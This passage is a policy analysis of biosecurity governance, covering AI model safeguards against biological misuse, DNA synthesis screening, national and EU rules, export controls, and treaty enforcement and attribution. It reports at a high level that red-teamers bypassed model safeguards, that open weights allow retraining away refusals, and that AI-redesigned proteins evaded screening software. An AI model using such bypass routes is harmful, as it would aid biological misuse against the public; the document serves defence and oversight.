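Classifiers help, but they can be bypassed. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers had cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks on an older Claude model from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Bypassing them was getting harder, though. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

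Companies have since replaced those models, and it is hard to tell whether the safeguards on the current ones are better. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, to compare them between companies, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. If one company reports that 4% of attacks succeed and another reports 10%, the second may have tested with stronger attacks.

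GovAI makes seven recommendations. It wants companies to report their results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests. Without that last figure, a company whose model refused to discuss biology could get a perfect score. GovAI also wants companies to report how easily someone can bypass a safeguard and what the model can then do.

GovAI also recommends a separate judgement for each major version, because a company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends strengthening safeguards as a model's uplift grows within a capability tier. Under a tier system like Anthropic's, a model that has just passed CB-1 and one that has almost reached CB-2 are in the same tier, although the second could be far more dangerous.

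GovAI's most important criticism is that current tests mostly examine the model and leave out access controls and monitoring. As a rough calculation, if 4.4% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, a persistent user needs about 23 attempts on average to get one answer. That is a poor result for a classifier working alone. But the user also leaves about 22 blocked requests on record, and a company that reads its records could close the account long before the 23rd attempt. Published test results usually report the success rate but not how quickly the company would notice the attempts.

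Outside testing of AI models is growing. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which would let testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testing only the public version might not reveal this.

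### Trusted access for vetted researchers

With trusted access, a company can keep a strict classifier for the public and use a more lenient one for vetted researchers. GovAI supports these programmes as models become more useful to science, but wants companies to add other oversight when they relax a model's own restrictions. A company could, for instance, keep fuller records of what vetted users do.

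Vetting can confirm someone's identity much more reliably than their intentions. Even an honest institute can employ a dishonest person or lose control of its account.

Companies have also used early access to give defenders a head start. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic let selected companies and agencies use Mythos before its wider release to find and fix weaknesses in their software. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Fable followed two months later, officials who doubted its safeguards had to improvise. Defenders would need a much longer head start in biology, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while programmers can often fix a software flaw within days.

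### Open-weight models and biological design tools

Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because they depend on the company running the model. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can retrain it to comply.

When someone copies a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are limits on what the model knows. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered biological threat material out of the training data for a set of small language models. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as they would have without filtering, and they resisted considerable later training meant to restore the missing knowledge. They could still use such material if someone supplied it. Filtering therefore protects best against users who don't already have the information, usually novices.

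Developers of biological design tools also leave hazardous data out of training, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes as increasingly common. The team behind Evo 2, a genome language model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Excluding data is a weaker barrier against experts, who may have relevant data and know how to train a model further. But the National Academies found that good data on how viruses behave are scarce, so laboratories that produce new data could help by sharing the most sensitive sets only with vetted colleagues.

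Few biological design tools have safeguards. In one count of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% did. Many come from university groups that have no staff to monitor users and that publish their code so that others can check and build on it. Refusals are also harder to build into design tools than into chatbots. A chatbot's user has to describe a goal in words, but a design tool may receive only a sequence and some desired properties.

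A company can still control a design tool when its own chatbot operates the tool for a user. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the chatbot and the tool together may have abilities that testers miss when they test each one separately.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A design on a computer cannot harm anyone until someone makes the organism or toxin. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, so those companies can check both the sequence and the buyer.

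Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order. A match alone proves little, since vaccine laboratories order such sequences for good reasons. The supplier also checks that the customer exists, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the material. It can ask questions, refuse to sell or alert the authorities.

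DNA suppliers began screening orders before any government required it. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, whose members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. Membership is voluntary, so a company can stay out, save money by not screening, and undercut the companies that do.

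AI has weakened screening that compares DNA orders with known sequences. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study, led by Microsoft researchers, which found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Updates to the software caught more of them, but not all. The team worked only on computers and did not establish whether the redesigned proteins would be harmful. The study shows that software makers can respond once they are told about a weakness, and that they will have to keep doing so as design tools improve.

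An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues that future software must assess what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. That would be a better test, but it depends on predicting function from sequence, which is still unreliable for much of biology. Customer checks matter more in the meantime, because a buyer with no laboratory or no explanation for the order is suspicious regardless of the software's result.

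Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The machine's maker has to build in screening or check each job over the internet.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Someone placing such an order with a random supplier would run a high risk of being caught, but almost none if they knew which suppliers were careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want enough secrecy to stop buyers from working that out. This goal is hard to reconcile with lists of certified suppliers, which honest buyers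 need if the law limits which suppliers they can use.

### The rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

The United States has gone furthest in requiring DNA screening, but only for recipients of federal money. Government guidance began in 2010 as voluntary good practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, and an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

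NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

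Earlier rules relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards and test software and suppliers by trying to get past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to make sure their own purchases follow the rules.

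The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap because terrorist groups are unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A later president could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

Three American specialists welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though some of its key wording remains vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out the many benchtop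 machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and test attacks, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter*. Major American suppliers also support a law covering the whole market because it would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. NTI wants Congress to combine the existing bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

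An American law could have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market may persuade foreign suppliers to screen without any treaty. This is plausible for companies that want American customers, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would not have this incentive.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone in the country who makes or uses synthetic DNA, but it is not legally binding. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate.

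The cost of screening does not look prohibitive. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software already exists. The benefit is much less well established than the low cost, because it depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent, and there is very little evidence on either.

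The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening a legal requirement in the EU. The Commission justified common rules on the grounds that national rules on products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens differ or do not exist. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal includes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers. It would also create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

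The advisory group could alert regulators to design tools that the AI Act probably misses, but monitoring these tools would not give it power over their developers. The Biotech Act would help mainly at a later stage, when someone tried to turn a design into DNA, regardless of whether the designer had used a chatbot, a small protein model or no AI at all.

The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, which decide on it "on an equal footing", according to the Parliament's summary. In June, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement on a companion directive, not on the separate regulation that contains the screening rules. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* explains that the directive deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

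### Export controls

Countries use export controls to carry out their duty under Article III of the Convention. A company that wants to send a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment abroad must apply for a licence, and officials look at the buyer and the stated use. Many countries base their lists on those of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 governments that does not include China or Russia.

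These controls suit physical goods, which have to cross a border. Sellers' records of Iraq's growth medium imports helped to expose the programme, but only after the goods had arrived. Software is harder to control because officials cannot stop a download at a port. Smith and colleagues report that the growth of biotechnology has increased the volume of controlled transfers, particularly of software and technology. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that someone can use an advanced protein model through a browser without any transfer of regulated material.

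Export rules also generally exempt public information, so a company might need a licence to send an unpublished model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone. A US rule issued in January 2025, for example, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models but exempted models with published weights. In May, just before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

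Closing the exemption would be burdensome because governments would have to decide which scientific publications to license, and most would concern ordinary medicine. A narrow rule for a few tools shown to be dangerous would be easier to defend, but someone would have to test the tools before release, which usually nobody does.

### Why compute thresholds miss small biological models

Compute thresholds work reasonably well for language models because these models learn from huge amounts of text, and more training generally gives them a wider range of abilities. Very few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so regulators know which ones to watch.

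Biological models are trained for narrower tasks and can learn them from less data, so the smallest ESM3 protein model falls far below the AI Act's threshold. However, a model's danger depends on its data as well as its size.

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting duties at 10^26 operations for models in general, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold matches the one in the Commission's guidelines, so it would also have missed the smallest ESM3 model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

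Lowering the biological threshold further, to 10^21, would bring regulators reports from many university groups, nearly all of them doing harmless work, and regulators would still not learn what each model could do. A threshold that combined computing with the type of training data would better select the models to regulate. For example, developers could be required to test any model trained on detailed data about human viruses, whatever its size. Regulators would then depend on developers to describe their data honestly.

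### Can a state simply go round the checks?

A state programme can download or train a model, make its own DNA and take pathogens from its own laboratories or from nature. The state can also issue its own export licences. If the most dangerous biological weapons come from states, then the safeguards at AI companies and DNA suppliers burden honest customers while guarding against the lesser threat.

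The objection is right about states, but it assumes that only the largest threat is worth reducing. A small group usually cannot build its own synthesiser or hire a team to train a model. The trial with beginners showed that such a group is already unlikely to succeed, and each further obstacle lowers its chances. If it has to pass three checks that each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently, fewer than 3% of attempts get past all three. The same checks may not stop any attempts by a state with its own resources.

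Assuming that the checks fail independently probably overstates the protection they give, because a group with money and a convincing front can pass several of them for the same reason. Aum Shinrikyo used front companies to buy chemicals and equipment. An insider may not need to deceive anyone. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who already had access to the bacteria through his job. Access controls and supervision inside laboratories would do more to stop such a person than any check on AI use or DNA orders.

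States also sometimes use outside suppliers. Scientists in Anthropic's cases used Claude for state-linked research even though the company does not offer it in their countries, presumably because it was better or more convenient than their domestic options. Refusing them somewhat slows the programme and reduces the quality of its work. The effect is smaller when freely available models are close to the best ones, so refusal achieves less each time a developer publishes a capable model.

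## Investigating, attributing and punishing a violation

A government that suspects another of breaking the Convention can ask for talks or complain to the UN Security Council. If someone seems to have used a biological weapon, the government can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. In 2022 Russia used both talks and the Security Council to pursue its complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, but no independent expert body ever examined the evidence. None of the three routes leads automatically to a penalty, so punishing a state is up to other governments. Individuals are easier to punish, as long as some police force can arrest them.

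### Consultation under Article V

Article V obliges the parties to cooperate in "solving any problems" with the treaty, as Think Global Health explains. *Treaties are like Roses* (Zanders, 2022) describes a procedure the parties added later, which lets any of them request a formal meeting that must take place within 60 days. They have met this way only twice. The first meeting, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread a crop pest, and it ended without a firm conclusion.

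Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, claiming that the United States was funding weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, treats the claim as an escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) starts from a real and public 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry. Washington said the money paid for safer storage of pathogens and better detection of disease. The dispute was therefore about the purpose of the funding, which funding documents cannot settle.

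Delegates from 89 parties met privately in Geneva. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), the accused governments, the United States and Ukraine, both replied, 42 parties made statements, and the meeting reached no consensus on the outcome. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counts eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that backed the United States and Ukraine. That majority could not produce a finding because doing so required consensus, and the meeting had no inspectors to send.

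### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

Under Article VI, a party can lodge a complaint with the Security Council and should include all the evidence it has. The Council does not have to investigate. If it does, every party must cooperate, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains. On 24 October 2022, Russia lodged the first such complaint in the Convention's history. It attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, with a report due by 30 November.

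On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the Council's other ten members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) reports several members' reasons. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires, and that nobody could finish such an inquiry in 28 days. Norway objected that the accuser had written the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted members to agree first on when and how to use Article VI. China argued that some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva.

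In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos attributes the defeat to Russia's unconvincing evidence, and on that evidence the Council was right to refuse. But under the same procedure, a state with a well-founded complaint would also have to persuade diplomats within days or weeks, without a technical body to assess its documents first. A commission made up of the Council's own members would have repeated the same political argument.

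### What the veto means for accusations

A resolution of this kind needs nine votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. Russia's draft got only two votes, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. But if Ukraine complained about Russian laboratories and the other fourteen members wanted an investigation, Russia could veto it. A permanent member can also protect an ally, as Russia did in 2017 when it used its veto to end the mandate of the UN team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

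The UN Charter contains a partial remedy. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on measures to settle it peacefully, which probably include an order to investigate. Council members have mostly ignored this rule since the UN's early years. It would not have changed the result in 2022, because with Russia and the United States both abstaining, only China would have voted for the draft. The rule could matter for a complaint with wide support, but an ally of the accused could still veto the investigation, and the rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force.

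In the Syrian case, other governments bypassed the Security Council. The UN General Assembly set up a body in 2016 to collect evidence for prosecutors, and in 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks. Both decisions needed only a majority, which in the OPCW's case was two-thirds. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have no organisation of their own that they could authorise to name those responsible.

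### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons at the request of any member state, without a Security Council vote. The mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987, has no standing team and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The Secretary-General has activated it three times over chemical weapons and never over biological ones, according to Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an NTI-commissioned collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues.

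The mechanism covers only the use of weapons. Russia could not have relied on it in 2022 to investigate alleged weapons development, and nobody could use it against a government that was still designing an agent on a computer. Investigators also need permission to enter the country. A victim state will usually give it, but a government that has attacked its own people may not. Even a successful mission may not identify the attacker. In 2013 a UN team confirmed that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin near Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

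The mechanism is also poorly suited to outbreaks of unknown origin, because a government has to allege a deliberate attack to trigger it and may have no grounds for doing so while doctors are still trying to identify the disease. The World Health Organization would probably arrive first, but its experience is with natural outbreaks. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office, with a small permanent team that could start work before anyone made an accusation. Such a team would be more useful if the agent were AI-designed, since the first sign of it might be an illness that no doctor recognised.

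### How investigators work out who did it

Attribution means working out who made or released a biological agent. Epidemiologists begin by establishing who fell ill, when and where, because a natural outbreak and a release from one point often produce different patterns of cases. Geneticists compare the agent with samples from known laboratories and outbreaks. Intelligence officers and detectives then try to connect a laboratory to the people who gave the orders.

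The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows how much each method can contribute. Scientists found four distinctive genetic variants in the attack material and looked for them in about a thousand samples of the same strain. Only eight samples contained all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at a US Army laboratory. Several people had access to the flask, so the FBI examined laboratory records and the suspects' movements. After nearly seven years it settled on one scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Investigators could demand samples from every laboratory in the United States, but they would probably get none from a foreign state's military institute.

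Sometimes an insider helps reveal that an outbreak was an attack. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars. Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the cult was responsible a year later, after its leader accused former aides and police found a matching strain in its laboratory. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) includes the case in its history of bioterrorism.

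Giordano (2026) notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that European governments used the Munich Security Conference to report the use of epibatidine, a nerve poison found in South American frogs. They said it was in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in an Arctic prison in 2024. Chemical analysis could identify the poison but not who administered it, so the case against the Russian state, which denies responsibility, depends largely on who had access to a prisoner in its custody.

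### How well algorithms identify a laboratory

Genetic engineers tend to reuse favourite pieces of DNA and join them in familiar ways, so a computer can learn to guess which laboratory built a sequence. Researchers usually test this on plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories use as tools) from the public collection of Addgene, a non-profit that distributes them.

In 2018 Alec Nielsen and Christopher Voigt tested a neural network on this collection. Ethan Alley and colleagues published a better method in 2020, and an open competition that year improved the results again.

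| Test | First guess correct | Correct laboratory among the ten best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Competition winner | about 82% | about 95% |

These are impressive results for a choice among more than a thousand laboratories. But the laboratories had all published their work, and the algorithms had been trained on other examples from them. A secret weapons laboratory would not be in the collection, so an algorithm that had to choose a known laboratory would choose an innocent one. Plasmids are also much simpler than whole pathogens.

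A government could not responsibly impose sanctions based on a ranked list whose top name is wrong about one time in five, even under favourable conditions. The method is more useful for generating leads. The competition also scored how well the programs could rule out laboratories, and ruling them out could save investigators a lot of time.

### If an AI model wrote the sequence

AI-generated designs would probably weaken this kind of evidence. If a model generates the sequence, it may reflect the model's design patterns more than the laboratory's, and thousands of people may use the same model. The plasmid tests can't show how large this effect would be, because their data predate today's design tools.

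Other evidence would remain, because someone would still have to buy materials, make the agent, test it and release it. An AI company's records of its users' requests may add to this evidence. Researchers have also proposed watermarks, hidden patterns that would identify a protein as the product of a particular model. Records and watermarks both depend on the user going through a service that keeps records or adds the mark, and a state with its own copy of a model has no reason to use one.

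### The American findings and the denials

The US State Department (2025) reports to Congress on whether other countries comply with the Convention. The findings below come from its April 2025 report, which covers 2024.

| Country | US finding | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute; no declaration of its military sites |
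| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Ability to produce and engineer agents; no declaration since a blank one in 1990 |
| China | Activities raise concerns; may not have destroyed its past programme | Military research on toxins, missing from its declarations |
| Iran | Activities raise concerns; has not given up its intention to do weapons research | Toxin research and production capacity; two incomplete declarations since 2011 |

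All four governments reject these accusations. Russia and China say they comply fully and accuse the United States of hiding its own military work. North Korea denies having biological weapons, and Iran says its research is defensive or medical. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* compares such allegations with what states declare about themselves.

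The difference between a violation and a concern matters because the State Department does not claim that China or Iran has an offensive programme today, or that any of the four countries has made an AI-developed weapon. It judges only that China could probably use public AI tools to advance work with weapons applications.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the strongest evidence, if it exists, is secret. The evidence the department has published would also fit a government that was merely secretive about its defences. The Stimson Center found that American statements on North Korea had changed over the years, from describing a mature weapons programme to describing research and infrastructure and back again. The NTI collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, 3 only considered one and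 18 probably never had one. About two in five suspicions were therefore probably wrong, although the error rate for recent American findings may be higher or lower.

Since 1984, Washington has accused Moscow of violations but has never lodged a complaint under Article VI. A complaint would have met a veto and might have forced American officials to reveal their sources. The State Department says that in 2024 it also held no discussions with Russia or Iran about their compliance.

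### Sanctions and countermeasures

The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what would happen after someone detected a violation of an arms treaty. He doubted that world opinion would hurt the violator much, because people would soon forget. Amanda Moodie Muldowney takes up his question in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues and finds that governments still have few good answers.

Sanctions are the usual choice because a government can impose them quickly and without Security Council approval. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies linked to chemical and biological weapons programmes, along with four companies that supported them. Sanctions can make it harder for an institute to buy equipment, but there is no sign that they have changed Russian policy. Muldowney reports that sanctions tend to work better when many countries take part and the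 target knows exactly what it must do to end them. The second condition is hard to meet here because a government could hardly prove that it had closed a programme it denies having, unless it let inspectors in.

International law also allows countermeasures. A state injured by another's breach may suspend some of its own obligations towards the violator, for instance under a trade agreement, until the violator complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force, and Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention rules out responding with a biological weapons programme. If the violator has a secret programme but has attacked nobody, governments could disagree about which states, if any, count as injured.

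### Force, and the 1998 strike on Sudan

The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A biological attack could qualify as an armed attack, but running a suspicious laboratory would not. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but imminence would be very hard to show for a weapon still in development.

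On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier. American officials said that soil from near the factory contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden. James Lewis's article for CEPA describes this as a suspicion of biological weapons, but the officials suspected chemical weapons.

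The factory was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines. The US government never released the sample for others to test, and a chemist working for the owner found no trace of the substance in samples from the site. In 1999 the government unfroze the owner's assets instead of defending the freeze in court, but the Clinton administration continued to say the strike was justified. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council never did.

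A single soil sample would be even weaker evidence in a biological case. The chemical the Americans reported has few ordinary uses, but a dangerous bacterium may be in a laboratory for vaccine work or live naturally in the local soil. Before using force, a government would need at least results from several independent laboratories and evidence of purpose, such as documents or witnesses. Even this evidence can be wrong, as the false informant on Iraq showed.

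### Punishing people

Criminal law is the most developed part of enforcement. Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, requires states to outlaw the manufacture, acquisition, possession, development, transfer or use of biological weapons by non-state actors. Their laws must also cover attempting, assisting or financing these acts. States must also control exports and secure dangerous materials.

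The resolution defines non-state actors as people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, so it was not aimed at scientists in an official weapons programme. A committee reviews states' actions and arranges help for them, but does not investigate or punish states that have done too little.

US law allows life imprisonment for anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon or helps a foreign state to do so. It also covers Americans who commit the crime abroad. National laws have worked against small plots. German police stopped one in Cologne in 2018, after an Islamist had made the toxin ricin. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison and later sentenced his wife to eight.

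The International Criminal Court in The Hague can try individuals, including heads of state. In December 2017 its member states amended its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, to make it a war crime to use weapons based on biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". An AI-designed agent is therefore covered. The amendment has three large limits:

- It applies to use in an armed conflict and not to development or possession. A peacetime attack might count as a crime against humanity if it was part of a wider attack on civilians.
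- It does not apply to the nationals or territory of a member state that has not accepted it, and most members have not.
- Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and the United States are not members. The Security Council could refer a case to the court anyway, but a permanent member could veto that too.

National courts can sometimes act when the international court cannot. Under universal jurisdiction, a state may prosecute certain grave crimes wherever they happened and whatever the suspect's nationality. Muldowney cites cases that lawyers and prosecutors have pursued in Germany, France and Sweden over chemical attacks in Syria. But immunity can block such cases. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he was still president when judges issued it, and sitting heads of state are immune in foreign courts. Judges could seek his arrest again only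 because he had since lost power.

### Could a model's developer be liable?

A developer would rarely be guilty of a crime just because its model helped an attacker. Offences such as the American one require knowledge, and the EU's Terrorism Directive requires a terrorist purpose. A company that learned what a customer was doing and continued to help would be much more likely to be guilty. The Rome Statute has an even stricter requirement for aiding a war crime, since the helper must act for the purpose of facilitating it.

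Civil claims for damages are more plausible. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove Islamic State's accounts, because the victims' families had not shown that the companies consciously took part. Plaintiffs alleging negligence or a defective product would not need to show this. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against a chatbot's maker over a teenager's suicide, though the parties settled before trial. In a case over a biological attack, the AI company would argue that the attacker's crime relieved it of responsibility.

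European victims may find it easier to get compensation. A revised EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The company cannot escape liability just because someone else's act contributed to the harm. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, which would protect many university design tools.

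Proving causation would be difficult in any court. The victims would need to show that the model's answer made a real difference to someone who could also have used textbooks or another model. Evidence of uplift would matter to judges, but it is uncertain, as the wide range of possible effects in the Boston trial shows. A company that had skipped its own safety tests would have a much weaker defence than one that had followed them. Even a successful claim might recover only a small part of the losses from a large epidemic, because those losses would exceed what any company could pay.

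### Deterrence without full verification

Yassif, Korol and Kane accept that full verification may never be possible. They argue that states could still conclude that biological weapons are not worth having if openness, attribution and accountability improved. More openness would ease false suspicions and occasionally expose a violation. Better attribution would make a secret attack riskier, and a clear system of accountability would create consequences for those caught. They intend this approach for states, which have something to lose. For terrorists, they prefer to restrict access to materials and skills.

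Enforcement is weak because an attacker is punished only if investigators identify it and other governments then act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators would identify a secret attacker 60% of the time and that other governments would seriously punish 25% of identified attackers. The attacker then faces a 15% chance of punishment. Perfect attribution would raise that chance only to 25%, whereas punishing every identified attacker would raise it to 60% with no improvement in forensic science.

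Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher formerly at Oxford, roughly estimates in the same collection that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He guesses that about half of the motive for seeking these weapons is the chance to attack in secret, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. Attribution would do little to deter a state that wants its enemies to know about the weapon, or a terrorist group that claims responsibility. He thinks better intelligence on secret programmes would probably achieve more. His reasoning is sound, though the figures are one expert's judgement.

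Bertherat and colleagues, in their chapter, doubt that transparency can do much without a trusted way to clear up questions and investigate allegations. Selected facts from an open laboratory can also feed a disinformation campaign, which is roughly what happened to Ukraine.

Muldowney's doubts are about punishment. Few governments have announced how they would respond to a biological attack, so a potential attacker has to guess. A victim may stay silent to avoid exposing weak defences or starting a war. The record on chemical weapons is not encouraging. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, an unusually united response, but the suspects have never stood trial. Yassif, Korol and Kane want governments to agree in advance which responses fit which violations. Patrick and Barton want like-minded governments to work together on penalties, which avoids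 the veto but lets the accused call the result one-sided.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, would put more effort into persuading governments that biological weapons are not worth the trouble. She argues that most programmes failed to produce a working weapon, and that even the American and Soviet ones achieved less than their cost would suggest. She expects AI to help with some steps but create new problems that only experts can solve. Her approach does not require proof of guilt or agreement on penalties, but it would be less effective if AI made the practical work much easier.
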